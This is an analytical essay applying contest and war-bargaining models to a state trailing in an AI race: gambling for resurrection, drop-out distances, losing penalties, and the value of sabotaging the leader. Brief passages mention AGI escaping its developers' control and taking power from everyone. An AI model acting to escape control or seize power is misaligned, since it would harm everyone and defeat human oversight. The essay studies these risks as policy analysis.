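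A string stretched tightly over the top of the curve also shows which gamble is best for the ruler. Wherever the string is above the curve, the ruler does best by gambling between the two points where they meet. For a ruler who expects 30 percent of the dispute, those points are at 0 and about 61 percent, so the best gamble wins 61 percent of the dispute with a probability of 0.49 and nothing otherwise. The average is still 30 percent, but the ruler's chance of keeping office rises from 0.2 percent to about 46 percent. The ruler accepts a better-than-even chance of total defeat because getting only the expected 30 percent would already be enough to end the ruler's career.

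Goemans and Fey point out that the ruler would also accept some gambles with a worse average outcome. If the chance of success in this example fell from 49 percent to 10 percent, the country would get only 6 percent of what is in dispute on average. But the ruler would have a 9 percent chance of survival, compared with 0.2 percent without the gamble.

Rulers in Goemans and Fey's model care only about office, and their attitude to risk comes from how the selectorate treats them, so they can take big risks without a reckless temperament. In Downs and Rocke's model, a ruler is adventurous or timid by nature, and the public does not know which.

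The selectorate would do better if it could make a binding promise to keep a ruler who accepts a bad settlement. In the earlier example, such a promise would save the country 29.5 on average. But nothing would hold the selectorate to its word after the settlement, so the ruler has no reason to believe the promise.

### Whether the rival will pay to prevent the gamble

Goemans and Fey also model the rival, which may be able to offer the losing ruler enough to prevent the gamble. In their bargaining game, the first country either proposes a division of what is in dispute or gambles. If it makes a proposal, the second country either accepts it or rejects it and gambles. Either side can add risk to the outcome, but neither can remove risk the other has added.

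Suppose the first country is ahead and expects to win 80 percent of the dispute, leaving 20 percent for the laggard. The leading country's ruler needs 50 percent for an even chance of staying in office. The laggard's ruler may need more or less, depending on how much the outcome matters to the selectorate, which Goemans and Fey represent with a number α. Each member of the laggard's selectorate supports the ruler with a probability of α times the laggard's share, so the lower α is, the more the ruler must win to have the same chance of staying in office. With 200 people in each selectorate, their formulas give the following results.

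| | Laggard's selectorate demands more (α = 0.75) | Laggard's selectorate demands less (α = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Share the laggard's ruler needs for an even chance of keeping office | 67% | 40% |
| That ruler's chance of keeping office by gambling | 23% | 39% |
| Smallest share that ruler would accept instead of gambling | 60% | 38% |
| Leader's ruler's chance of keeping office after paying that share | 8% | 95% |
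| Leader's ruler's chance of keeping office if the laggard gambles | 76% | 82% |

In the first case, the laggard's ruler would demand 60 percent of what is in dispute to give up the gamble, although the laggard expects only 20 percent from continuing as before. The leader's ruler would almost certainly lose office by conceding that much, so the leader makes an offer the laggard will reject and lets it gamble. In the second case, the leader concedes 38 percent, and both sides avoid the risk.

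When α is below 1, no division can satisfy both selectorates. With α at 0.75, for example, the two rulers need 50 and 67 percent of what is in dispute, which adds up to more than the whole. With α at 1.25, they need 50 and 40 percent, which leaves room for a deal. Goemans and Fey prove that for large selectorates, the laggard gambles whenever α is below 1 and accepts a settlement whenever it is above 1, as long as the leader offers one.

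If the laggard moves first, its ruler gambles straight away. Making an offer instead would mean giving up the threat to gamble, and the leader could then refuse and keep what it already expected to win. Goemans and Fey expect their main findings to hold under more realistic bargaining, in which both sides can make offers, but they do not prove it.

A ruler who can reward supporters in other ways needs less from the war. Goemans and Fey illustrate this by contrasting Britain's willingness to extend the vote during the First World War with the German elite's refusal to share power. Their argument also implies that a leading state might have a strong interest in its rival's domestic politics, since what it must offer in a deal depends on what the rival's ruler needs to survive.

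### How this differs from diversionary war

Goemans and Fey call their model one of diversionary war, which usually means a war that a ruler starts to distract people from trouble at home or rally them behind the government. A ruler who gambles for resurrection may also fear losing office, but that danger comes from the conflict itself.

The two motives have different remedies. A ruler who picks a fight because of a recession has less reason to do so once the economy recovers, but a recovery may do little for a ruler whose position depends on the result of a war the country is losing. The motives can also lead to different targets. A state trailing in AI that attacked the leader's data centres could be gambling to avoid defeat, whereas one that provoked a weak neighbour to distract its public would be starting a diversionary war, which would do nothing to close the gap in AI.

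### Whether a state as a whole would gamble

A ruler or a state will gamble in this way only if there is a limit on how much worse off failure could leave it, and if the best result of an available gamble would avoid defeat. The versions about rulers also require that the country bear losses that the ruler does not.

A state that acts as a single decision-maker cannot pass its losses to anyone else. In the example of the offensive, it settles, because −20 is better than −49.5. It would gamble only if defeat were nearly as bad as a failed gamble. A rival's breakthrough in AI could make defeat that bad if it gave the rival a decisive advantage.

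A settlement may not protect the losing side either. Goemans points out that a settlement usually makes the winner stronger, and so better able to demand more later. At Munich in 1938, Hitler promised that the Sudetenland would be his last demand. Czechoslovakia gave it up, along with its main border defences, and Germany invaded the rest of the country the following March. A side that simply stops fighting can also end up worse off. In February 1918 some of the new Bolshevik leaders, Trotsky in particular, thought that Russia could end its war with Germany by refusing to fight. The Germans advanced and then imposed harsher terms.

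If the leader can keep taking more from a rival that has stopped, quitting is less attractive than the contest models suggest.

To include this danger in the example, suppose that the settlement's result for the country is −20 if the winner keeps its promises and −60 if it breaks them. The offensive still has an average result of −49.5. Even a ruler who cares only about the country should then choose the offensive if they think the winner is more than about 74 percent likely to break its promises, because the offensive would have the better average result. An AI leader with a decisive advantage could break its promises with few consequences for itself, so a trailing state might reasonably put the chance that high. A deal that left the trailing state able to defend itself would lower that chance.

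However, defeat is often not the worst possible result. Suppose the country would lose 60 for certain by doing nothing. The offensive is then worthwhile only if the loss from failure is less than about 72, a fifth more than the loss from the defeat it is meant to prevent. A failed attack on a nuclear-armed rival could bring a far larger loss. A failed bet on an untried AI design would mainly lose the money spent on it, as long as the design itself was not dangerous. The argument is therefore stronger for risky research than for a strike on the leader.

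There may also be no suitable gamble. Goemans and Fey let rulers choose any gamble with the right average outcome, but they acknowledge that real rulers have fewer options. A research bet that might let the laggard catch up in five years is useless if the leader will finish in one. A high-variance gamble also does not help if even its best result would leave the laggard unsafe.

States are also not single decision-makers, so a ruler who fears losing office could still take a gamble that is bad for the country. But it is unclear whether a ruler would lose office after losing an AI race. A military defeat is hard to hide, whereas the public may not notice that another country has better AI, or may not blame the government for it. On Debs and Goemans's account, a ruler who expected to stay in office after losing would be more willing to compromise.

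Goemans's theory of regimes does not obviously predict that the United States or China would gamble if it were losing. The United States is a democracy, China's one-party government seems closest to his repressive and exclusionary type, and the theory predicts that both types settle. It might predict a gamble if falling behind in AI had visible consequences at home and the trailing state's ruler expected prison or worse even after a moderate setback.

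## Models in which the laggard gambles first and then quits

Contest theory and the gambling argument can both be right, depending on how far behind the laggard is. A laggard that is slightly behind may gain enough from a lucky leap to make trying worthwhile, while one that is far behind may not. In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu shows how the same player can go from gambling to giving up as the gap widens.

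Two players compete for a prize *P*, and each pays a cost *c* per year while it competes. Whoever is ahead finishes at rate λ and takes the whole prize. The player behind cannot finish until it overtakes its rival. Either player can stop at any time, but a player that stops cannot return and gets nothing. Both can see the gap between them and discount the future at rate *r*.

Each player also chooses, from moment to moment, between a safe and a risky method of making progress. The safe method adds one unit a year, so a gap of three units means the leader is three years of safe work ahead. (Liu does not specify the unit of time; the examples here use years for convenience.) In a year, the risky method adds 1 + π units on average, with a standard deviation of σ. If π is 0 and σ is 1, it adds between 0 and 2 units in a year about two times in three. Occasionally it adds much more or sets the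 player back.

In equilibrium the laggard uses the risky method, however poor its average result, and quits once the gap reaches the drop-out distance *k*\*. It never plays safe because the leader could then do the same, which would keep the gap constant and make the leader certain to win. The laggard would be spending on a contest it could not win, so it would do better to quit.

Some numbers show why the leader sees things differently. Suppose λ is 0.2, so that the finish is five years away on average. Let *r* be 0.05 and σ be 1, let the risky method have the same average as the safe one, and let the prize be worth 50 years of costs. Measured in years of costs, Liu's equations then give these values for a player's position:

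| Position | Value |
|---|---|
| Two years behind | 1.7 |
| One year behind | 6.4 |
| Level | 16.4 |
| One year ahead | 26.6 |
| Two years ahead | 32.0 |

A player that is one year behind would gain 10 by drawing level and lose less than 5 by slipping back another year, so it favors a gamble with even odds of either. A player that is one year ahead would gain about 5 from another year's lead and lose about 10 if its rival drew level. The value of each position in the race follows an S-shaped curve like the one in Goemans and Fey's model of rulers, but here the shape comes from the race itself, not from a ruler's fear of losing office.

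### Where the laggard quits

When the risky method has the same average as the safe one, Liu's equations have an exact solution. Let *x* be a player's lead, negative when it is behind, and let *V* be what it can expect to gain from that position. While the player is behind,

(*r* + λ)*V* = −*c* + ½σ²*V*″

and while it is ahead,

(*r* + λ)*V* = λ*P* − *c* + ½σ²*V*″.

The left side is the return that a position must earn to make up for delay and the chance that the contest ends. Both players pay *c*, but only the leader has a chance λ per year of winning the prize. The last term is the effect of the laggard's gambling, where *V*″ measures how sharply the value curve bends. The term is positive for the laggard, whose curve bends upward, and negative for the leader.

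Four conditions then fix the drop-out distance:

- At a gap of *k*\*, staying must be worth exactly what quitting is worth, which is zero.
- The value curve must also be flat at that point, because otherwise the player would gain by quitting a little earlier or later.
- With a lead of *k*\*, the rival leaves, so *V* equals the value of finishing alone, (λ*P* − *c*)/(*r* + λ).
- When the players are level, the curves for the two positions must meet with the same height and the same slope.

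Together, these conditions give

cosh(θ*k*\*) = (φ + √(φ² + 8))/4

where φ = λ*P*/*c*, θ = √(2(*r* + λ))/σ, and cosh *z* is the average of e<sup>*z*</sup> and e<sup>−*z*</sup>. Liu calls φ the profitability of the contest. It compares what the leader can expect to win in a year with what a year costs. If φ is 1, *k*\* is zero, and below 1 even the leader cannot cover its costs. The general condition in Liu's appendix reduces to the same equation when both players quit at the same distance and π is 0.

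In the example φ is 10, so cosh(θ*k*\*) is 5.1 and *k*\* is about 3.3. The laggard therefore gambles until it is about 3.3 years behind. The same equations without costs and discounting give it about a 25 percent chance of winning the contest when it is one year behind, 11 percent at two years and 2 percent at three.

The drop-out distance is proportional to σ. If the risky method's results vary half as much, the laggard quits at half the distance, and if they do not vary at all, it quits as soon as it falls behind, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' patent race. The size of the prize matters much less, because the chance of catching up falls so steeply with distance. A prize ten times larger raises *k*\* only from 3.3 to 6.5, and one a hundred times larger raises it to 9.8. A rough estimate of the prize may therefore be enough to predict roughly when a laggard will quit, but an error in σ changes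 the predicted distance in the same proportion.

Liu's laggard also spends the same amount every year until it leaves, so an observer could not predict its exit from its budget, but might from its choice of research projects. Spending varies in other models, such as the two-stage patent race of *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*. The follower there is already partly discouraged, investing less than the leader, while it gambles. It is more likely to choose a riskier path than a safer one that takes the same effort on average.

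### How good the gamble has to be

Liu divides risky methods into three classes by their average result. A method has a low return if it is no faster on average than the safe one (π ≤ 0), a high return if π/σ is at least ½√(*r* + λ) × *f*(φ), and a medium return if it falls in between. The function *f* rises from 0 to 1 as the contest becomes more profitable. In the example, the threshold for a high return is about 0.245, so the risky method must be about 25 percent faster than the safe one.

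The next table applies Liu's equations to five risky methods, keeping the other numbers from the example.

| Average yearly progress of the risky method | What the leader does | Gap at which the laggard quits |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Plays safe | 1.2 years |
| 0 | Plays safe | 1.8 years |
| 1 (same as the safe method) | Plays safe | 3.3 years |
| 1.1 | Plays safe up to a lead of 3.0 years, then takes the risk | 3.9 years |
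| 1.25 or more | Always takes the risk | 4.6 years |

In the first row, the gamble is so poor that the laggard expects to fall two years further behind the leader for every year it gambles. It still gambles when it is a year behind, because a lucky run is its only way to win. A poorer gamble makes the laggard give up sooner, but doesn't stop it from gambling at first.

With a high return, both players use the risky method because it is a good investment in its own right. With a medium return, a leader that is slightly ahead avoids the risky method, since a bad result could lose it the lead. When the laggard is close to quitting, however, the leader uses the risky method, because a good result would drive the laggard out and make the leader's victory certain, while a bad result would still leave the leader well ahead. The leader takes this risk only when the risky method is better on average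 than the safe one, whereas the laggard accepts any odds.

A leader may take risks, contrary to the common view that those in front play safe. A leader that suddenly adopts an ambitious new method may believe its rival is about to give up.

Liu proves that each class has only one equilibrium in which the players' values satisfy equations of the kind given above. It is not known whether there are other equilibria.

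### When the finish gets closer

With a higher finishing rate λ, the prize is likely to come sooner, so a laggard that catches up has fewer years of costs before it wins. But the laggard also has less time to catch up. Liu shows that *k*\* first rises with λ and then falls. In the table, λ varies while the other numbers stay as they were, with the risky method again as fast on average as the safe one.

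| Finishing rate λ | Average time to the finish | Gap at which the laggard quits | Laggard's chance of winning from one year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 2.3 years | 27% |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 3.3 years | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 3.1 years | 18% |
| 1 | 1 year | 2.7 years | 12% |

The distance peaks when the finish is about four and a half years away. A laggard three years behind would quit if the finish were 20 years away, gamble if it were five or two years away, and quit if it were one year away. So a trailing state might look resigned, then reckless, then resigned again, even if neither the gap nor its government's attitude to risk changed.

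The laggard's willingness to gamble falls only slowly as the finish gets closer, because a closer finish lowers the cost of competing as well as the chance of winning. Even if the finish is only about ten weeks away on average, the laggard still gambles at gaps of up to 1.7 years. Its chance of winning from one year behind is then only about 2 percent, but ten weeks of competing costs a fifth of a year's budget, and the prize is worth 50 years of budget.

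The table's four rows describe separate contests, each with a constant finishing rate, so they do not show how a laggard behaves as one contest nears its finish. In Liu's model a leader that has worked for ten years is no nearer the end than when it began. A laggard that expects the rate to rise, so that a finish now 20 years away will soon be five years away, may have a reason to stay in at a gap where the table shows it quitting.

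### If the laggard cannot leave

In *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007), the players choose only how much the gap between them varies. They cannot change its average movement or quit. In Cabral and Anderson's earlier working paper of the same title, the payoff is a steady income that increases with a player's lead but stays within fixed limits. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

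This laggard gambles at distances where Liu's laggard has already quit. Quitting would save it nothing, and because its income has a lower limit, falling further behind does it little extra harm. Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both players take risks while they are nearly level, so one of them soon pulls away. In Liu's model, the leader plays safe as soon as it is in front if the risky method has a low return.

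Which model fits a trailing state depends on whether quitting the AI race would end its losses. A state can save money by no longer trying to build the most advanced AI, but it will still have to live with the state that wins. If the winner's advantage keeps reducing the trailing state's security or income, that state is closer to the laggard in Anderson and Cabral's model, and may give up on AI research but keep taking risks elsewhere.

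Earlier work by Cabral describes the kind of gamble a laggard might choose. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), the players choose how to allocate their research but not how much to spend. A laggard that follows the same path as the leader tends to succeed and fail along with it, so the gap stays the same. The laggard therefore picks a different path even if it is less promising, and on average the leader's lead grows. A trailing state that bets on an unusual AI design could be making this kind of gamble even if the design is no more volatile than the leader's.

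### Contests with a deadline

*Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2025) models a contest that ends on a known date, whatever the players have achieved. (This Liu is Yun Liu, while *Hail Mary Pass* is by Chang Liu.) To win, a player must make two breakthroughs before the deadline. The leader already has one and the "chaser" has none. Breakthroughs come at a constant rate while a player is working, and neither player can choose a riskier kind of research. The leader is inclined to put off work.

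The chaser starts work at once and quits if she has made no breakthrough by a certain date. If she makes one before then, she continues until the contest ends. Suppose a breakthrough takes two years of work on average, the prize is worth ten years of costs, and the leader would start work immediately after the chaser's first breakthrough. By Chen and Liu's formula, the chaser then quits about eight months before the deadline. If the prize is worth twenty years of costs, she quits about three months before it.

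The chaser is one breakthrough behind throughout, so she gives up only because time is running out. At first she could plausibly make two breakthroughs before the deadline, but later even an immediate one would leave too little time for another. Liu's laggard can keep trying for longer partly because that contest has no deadline, so there is always some chance that the leader will take years to finish.

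Chen and Liu also compare a contest in which the leader learns of the chaser's first breakthrough with one in which the breakthrough stays secret. The chaser never quits earlier in the secret contest than in the public one. Announcing the breakthrough can prompt a leader that has been putting off work to start, which makes the breakthrough less valuable to the chaser. Secrecy could therefore prolong a trailing state's effort, but it would also make that effort harder for the leader to judge.

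The laggard may also give up when luck affects the result. In *To Fight or to Give Up?*, effort and luck determine each player's performance, and the better performer at the deadline wins. The players work hard while they are level, but their effort collapses quickly once one takes the lead. As in Chen and Liu's contest, they choose how much effort to make but cannot choose a riskier strategy.

Ice hockey has both a deadline and a risky option for the team that is behind. Late in a game, that team often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) explains that the team hopes for a quick goal and risks falling further behind. It has no reason to quit, because leaving saves almost nothing and losing by three goals usually counts the same as losing by one. Even so, a 2010 study by Beaudoin and Swartz found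 that National Hockey League coaches usually wait too long to pull the goalkeeper. Real laggards may therefore gamble later than the theory recommends, though one habit of hockey coaches is weak evidence about governments.

### What could move the drop-out point

The gamble in Liu's model affects only the laggard's own progress and, unlike sabotage, cannot slow the leader down. So *k*\* is the distance at which a state would give up on research gambles, but a state beyond it might still have a reason to disrupt its rival.

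A finishing rate that doesn't depend on the size of the lead is implausible in a contest with a fixed capability target, where a larger lead should mean an earlier finish. Letting the rate rise with the lead would have an unclear effect on the laggard, because *k*\* can rise or fall as λ increases. In the five-year example, a slightly higher λ would barely change *k*\*, and a much higher one would reduce it.

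In Liu's model, a laggard whose gamble fails loses only time and ground. *Optimal Strategies in a Sequential Contest with Failures* (2026) studies players who also suffer a separate loss when they fail, and measures that loss as a ratio to what the player would gain by winning. If both players' ratios are at least 1, at least one player always folds rather than gamble. There can be a range of conditions in which both stay in only if the product of the two ratios is less than 1. An untried AI design that might escape its developers' control could be this kind of gamble, and a state that took the danger seriously would quit earlier than Liu's formula implies.

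Liu's model also leaves out copying. With the diffusion in Gan's model, a trailing state could play safe for a while and still gain ground, although it would eventually need an advance of its own to overtake. It could also quit and return later from a better position. Liu's laggard cannot return after quitting, and even if it could, the leader would be further ahead each year.

In the main version of the model, the loser gets nothing, so quitting protects the laggard from any further loss. Liu extends the model by adding a prize for the loser and a chance for the laggard to win from behind. If the prize budget is small, the laggard stays in longest when the winner gets everything, but if the budget is large enough, an almost equal split keeps both players from ever quitting. A player that quits still gets nothing, so the loser's prize rewards staying in the race, unlike a deal that pays a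 state to stop.

Neither version includes a penalty for losing. A state that expected to lose its independence if its rival won would not be safe after quitting, and Liu's formula gives no drop-out distance for such a state.

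## How much the loser stands to lose

Gelder (2014), in *From Custer to Thermopylae*, adds a losing penalty to the theory of races. Two players who discount the future compete in a series of all-pay auctions, and the loser of the race suffers the penalty as well as missing the prize. Gelder finds that the laggard makes a last stand to avoid the penalty, and that the leader defends its lead when the laggard threatens it.

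The title refers to Custer at the Little Bighorn and the Spartans at Thermopylae, who both lost. A last stand in this kind of race usually fails too, but it can make the race much closer.

### Why a penalty is not enough by itself

A penalty for losing may not keep the laggard fighting. Suppose the prize and the penalty are both 100, and neither player discounts the future. The leader needs one more win and the laggard needs two. If the laggard quits, it loses 100.

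If the laggard wins the next battle, the players are level, and the last battle decides which of them gains 100 and which loses 100. Each would spend up to 200 on that battle, and 100 on average. The laggard would win half the time, so its winnings and penalties would cancel out on average, leaving it down the 100 it spent. Drawing level is therefore worth −100, the same as quitting, so the laggard gives up.

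The same holds for a penalty of any size. Suppose the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100. Because a race always has one winner and one loser, the payoffs would be the same if we charged both players 100 at the start and raised the prize to 200. Neither player can avoid the charge, so it does not affect their choices. The race is then an ordinary one for a larger prize, and the laggard quits as before.

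This equivalence also holds when luck affects who wins each battle. In the Tullock version of the race, a penalty as large as the prize doubles both players' efforts but leaves the laggard's chance of winning the next battle at a quarter.

If losing carries no penalty, discounting does not help the laggard either, because quitting and drawing level in an all-pay race are both worth nothing to it, whenever they happen.

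Together, the two give the laggard a reason to fight, because a delayed loss hurts less. If defeat means a loss of 100, the discount factor is 0.9 and the result takes effect one period after the deciding battle, losing now is worth −90. If the laggard wins and draws level, it still expects nothing better than a defeat, but one period later, which is worth −81. It will therefore spend up to 9 on the next battle.

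In general, if the penalty is *L*, the discount factor is δ and the leader needs *k* more wins, the most the laggard will spend on the next battle is

δ<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − δ)*L*

provided that the penalty is not many times larger than the prize. The expression is zero if there is no penalty (*L* = 0) or no discounting (δ = 1). In the example, the laggard's limit rises from 7.3 when the leader needs three wins to 8.1 when it needs two and 9 when it needs one. This is the last stand.

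Because the penalty is multiplied by 1 − δ, a last stand can be very small. If each battle takes three months and a state discounts the future by 5 percent a year, δ is about 0.987, and the laggard will spend at most about 1.3 percent of the penalty to stop the leader from finishing in the next battle. A patient state would fight hard just to postpone a loss only if it expected the loss to be very large. A ruler who expects to leave office in a few years might value the delay much more than the country does.

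### Landslides and close races

The laggard's chances depend on the size of the gap as well as the penalty. With the prize and the penalty still at 100 and the discount factor at 0.9, consider the case where the laggard needs three wins and the leader needs one. The leader would still be ahead after losing the next battle, so it has only 17 at stake, and the laggard wins that battle 26 percent of the time.

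If the laggard wins, it is only one win behind, and the leader has 171 at stake. As in the race with battle prizes, the leader defends a one-win lead much harder than a larger one. The laggard therefore spends nothing about 95 percent of the time and wins only 2.6 percent of these battles.

The next table varies the ratio of penalty to prize in a race to three wins between evenly matched players.

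| Penalty as a multiple of the prize | Laggard's chance in the next battle when it needs three wins and the leader needs one | Laggard's chance when it needs two wins and the leader needs one | Chance that the race ends 3–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 4.6% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 26% | 2.6% | 72% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 47% |

These results agree with Gelder's general finding that landslides occur when the prize is large relative to the penalty and that neck-and-neck races are common when the penalty is large relative to the prize.

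A closer race does not necessarily have a less certain outcome. Even with a penalty ten times the prize, the player that wins the first battle wins the race about 96 percent of the time. The laggard often narrows the gap to one win but rarely draws level. When it needs three wins and the leader needs one, it spends 45 on average in the next battle, nearly half the value of the prize. It does so mostly to delay defeat, since its chance of winning the race from there is only about 1.3 percent.

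In an experiment, Gelder and Kovenock (*Dynamic behavior and player types in majoritarian multi-battle contests*, 2015) found that the importance of the penalty for losing affected how often players made last stands and how often they surrendered.

### When only one side fears defeat

So far both players have faced the same penalty. If the prize is still 100 for both but only the laggard faces a penalty, also of 100, the laggard's chances improve. If the players were level, the laggard would have twice as much at stake in the last battle as the leader and would win it 75 percent of the time. Drawing level is then worth much more to the laggard than losing now, so when the leader is one win from victory and the laggard is two wins away, each has an even chance of winning the next battle. The laggard's chance of winning the race is about 38 percent, compared with 1.3 percent when the penalties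 were equal.

This effect can arise without discounting. A penalty for losing that falls only on the laggard works like a larger prize for it. This makes the laggard the stronger competitor, which can outweigh being behind.

A trailing state's behaviour therefore depends on its rival's fears as well as its own. If the leading state would be secure even after being overtaken, the laggard has more at stake and may keep competing from well behind. If each believes that the other's victory would be a disaster, a view that much of the writing on AI competition attributes to the United States and China, they have similar amounts to lose and the laggard's position is much weaker.

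### A tug-of-war can end in a standoff

McAfee's *Continuing Wars of Attrition* (2000) models a tug-of-war with discounting and a penalty for losing. If the players fight to the finish, both exert more effort as one of them approaches defeat. Konrad and Kovenock showed that without a penalty, the players fight in at most two neighbouring positions in the tug-of-war.

In a tug-of-war with a prize and a penalty of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, the trailing side will spend up to 13.9 on a battle when it is three steps from losing, 15.4 at two steps and 17.1 at one. Its chance of winning the battle still falls, from 22 percent to 21 and then 19, because the leader has more to gain from each battle. The last stand is larger than in the race, where the limit was 9, because a win in a race only keeps the leader where it is for another period. A win in a tug-of-war also pushes the leader back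 a step, so it postpones defeat by two periods.

A tug-of-war can also stop without a winner. Suppose the prize is only 50, the penalty is 100, and a draw is worth nothing to either side. If A pushes B to one step from defeat, B has 100 at stake before discounting, while A has 50. B wins that battle 75 percent of the time, and A's expected gain from it is zero. A therefore has no reason to push B that far, and neither side spends anything while the contest is in the middle.

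If the contest is not too long, the same payoffs also allow a second equilibrium, in which the players fight to the finish and both expect to do worse than in the standoff. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. A race to a fixed goal cannot settle into a standoff like this, because someone eventually reaches the goal unless both agree to stop.

McAfee also considers a contest between a side that defeat would destroy and a larger power that could withdraw. His examples include the American war in Vietnam and the contest between Microsoft and Netscape, a small firm that depended on its web browser. As the smaller side's potential loss grows without limit, the larger power can win only if it wins at once. But the larger power can usually fight more cheaply, which improves its chances. Netscape lost its market despite having far more at stake than Microsoft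 did.

### The case that losing would threaten a state's survival

Whether a state would make a last stand in an AI race therefore depends on how bad it would be to come second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the conclusion that states should race, but they reconstruct the reasoning of people who think coming second would be catastrophic. These people usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most capable humans in every kind of thinking. They argue that a state with AGI could automate most work and speed up research, and that the resulting economic and technological superiority would give it military superiority.

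On this view, the winner could also protect its lead. If AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI, each advance speeds up the next, and a small lead could quickly grow into one the trailing state could never close.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast of the coming decade in AI reportedly influenced American policymakers, wrote that the survival of the free world would be at stake. People who share this view most often fear that an authoritarian state would use its advantage to dominate the world permanently, end free elections and entrench its control over the population. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves accept that an opposing state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat to national security. That argument applies whichever state is ahead, so a trailing China would also have reason to fear an American victory.

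They illustrate the view with a table of payoffs. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. These numbers only rank the outcomes, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. Holding back while its rival races ranks last whether the state would lose a few export markets or its independence. But whether a laggard gambles or gives up depends on how much it would lose, so knowing that losing is its worst outcome is not enough to predict its behaviour.

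### The case that second place would be tolerable

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. If it could not, they argue, losing is much less frightening, partly because the other states could resist together. This suggests that a trailing state with strong allies should expect a smaller loss than one without them.

Nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt. If the laggard has submarine missiles that would survive a first strike, a leader with much better AI would still risk losing its cities by trying to conquer it, and so would fall short of the complete world domination in Bostrom's definition. To remove that risk, the leader would need to find the submarines, intercept nearly all of the missiles or disable the command system, and be confident that it had succeeded. Advanced AI might eventually make that possible, but a lead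 in AI research would not do so immediately. A nuclear deterrent would limit the laggard's losses, but it would not protect its export markets or its influence abroad. States with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally are more exposed.

The technology may also spread. In Gan's worked example, the laggard could catch up in a year if the leader stopped. Such a defeat would be permanent only if the leader used its time ahead to do something the laggard could not undo, such as disabling the laggard's weapons or cutting off its supply of chips. The leader could also keep its best systems secret, which would leave the laggard less to copy when it most needed to.

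A rival's victory might even leave the laggard better off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the case for rapid development, whose supporters expect AGI to speed up economic growth and cure diseases. Some of those benefits would probably cross borders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention that a liberal democracy with a decisive advantage might largely leave other states alone. A laggard that was sure of a share in the gains would have no reason to delay the end of the race, and if it valued earlier gains more than later ones, it would have a reason to welcome an early end. But it would be relying on the leader's goodwill, since it could not force a much stronger state to keep sharing.

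Finally, the leader may lose control of its own system. The first catastrophic risk Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list is that AGI with goals at odds with human values takes power from everyone, including the state that built it. The laggard would then suffer whether it had kept competing or quit years earlier.

If the trailing state's own system would be as dangerous as its rival's, this risk makes winning and losing worse by the same amount. It therefore gives the trailing state no extra reason to finish first, but it does give both sides a reason to finish later. A state that took the danger seriously would do better to slow the race than to overtake its rival, and it would be easier to bring into an agreement.

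These objections differ in how much they reduce the penalty for losing. Allies, nuclear weapons and the spread of technology make outright conquest less likely, while shared gains would matter mainly to a state that already felt safe. The danger of losing control of AI does not make defeat milder. Defeat would threaten the laggard's survival only if the leader turned its research lead into a way around the laggard's defences before the laggard caught up. No state has done anything like this with AI, and estimates of how likely it is rest on judgement.

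### How much a small chance of disaster matters

A state can fear losing without being convinced that its rival would dominate it. Suppose the prize is worth 100, being dominated is worth −1,000, and an ordinary second place is worth −10. The loser's expected penalty then depends mostly on the chance that the lead proves decisive. The table applies the earlier race to three beliefs about that chance, with a discount factor of 0.9, a leader one win from victory and a laggard three wins away. Both players hold the same belief and face the same costs.

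| Chance that the lead is decisive | Expected penalty | Laggard's average effort in the next battle | Laggard's chance of winning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 0.2 | 8% |
| 10% | 109 | 2.7 | 28% |
| 50% | 505 | 21 | 46% |

A state that puts the chance at 1 percent behaves almost as the discouragement argument predicts. At 50 percent, it spends about a hundred times as much from the same position. Two governments with the same AI programmes and the same gap to the leader could therefore behave very differently, because one thought second place would be tolerable and the other thought it would end its independence. A leader that wanted its rival to give up would benefit from making second place safer, and threats to dominate the losers would work against that.

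The figures also depend on the assumption that the laggard can postpone defeat by competing. In these models only one player advances in each battle, so a win for the laggard keeps the leader from moving forward. In AI research, a trailing state that trains a better model does not slow its rival's research, except where the two compete for the same chips or engineers. A state that expected to lose everything might still spend heavily on research if it had a real chance of overtaking. But if it only wanted to put off defeat, it would gain more by slowing the leader down through sabotage, the threat of sabotage or an agreement to pause.

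## What sabotage can buy a trailing state

None of the contest models so far includes an attack on the leader's project. In a tug-of-war, the laggard can push the leader back only by outspending it in a battle, and it doesn't try if it expects no gain from the next one. Sabotage might push the leader back without a battle, so it could appeal to a state that has no hope of outspending its rival.

### Pushing the leader back

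In the earlier tug-of-war, the states are numbered 0 to 6, the prize is worth 100 to each player, and the discount factor is 0.9. A wins at state 0, B wins at state 6, and the players are level at state 3. Konrad and Kovenock's formulas give the value of every state, so we can calculate the value of moving from one to another. Suppose A is one step ahead, in state 2, and B can make a single surprise attack on A's project.

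If the attack sets A back one step, the players are level in state 3. B gains nothing, because the fight there uses up the whole prize on average and B still expects zero, as it did in state 2. If the attack sets A back two steps, to state 4, A gives up and B wins the next two battles unopposed, which is worth 100 × 0.9² = 81 to B. From state 1, B would have to set A back three steps to gain the same amount.

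An attack that only restores parity is worth nothing to B, but A loses the 81 it expected to win. A would therefore give up as much as 81 to prevent the attack.

A penalty for losing makes parity slightly more valuable. The next table gives B's expected payoff with and without a penalty of 100, assuming the players fight to the finish.

| State after the attack | B's payoff with no penalty | B's payoff with a penalty of 100 |
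|---|---|---|
| 1 (B two steps behind) | 0 | −90 |
| 2 (B one step behind) | 0 | −81 |
| 3 (level) | 0 | −72.9 |
| 4 (B one step ahead) | 81 | 50.2 |
| 5 (B two steps ahead) | 90 | 72.9 |

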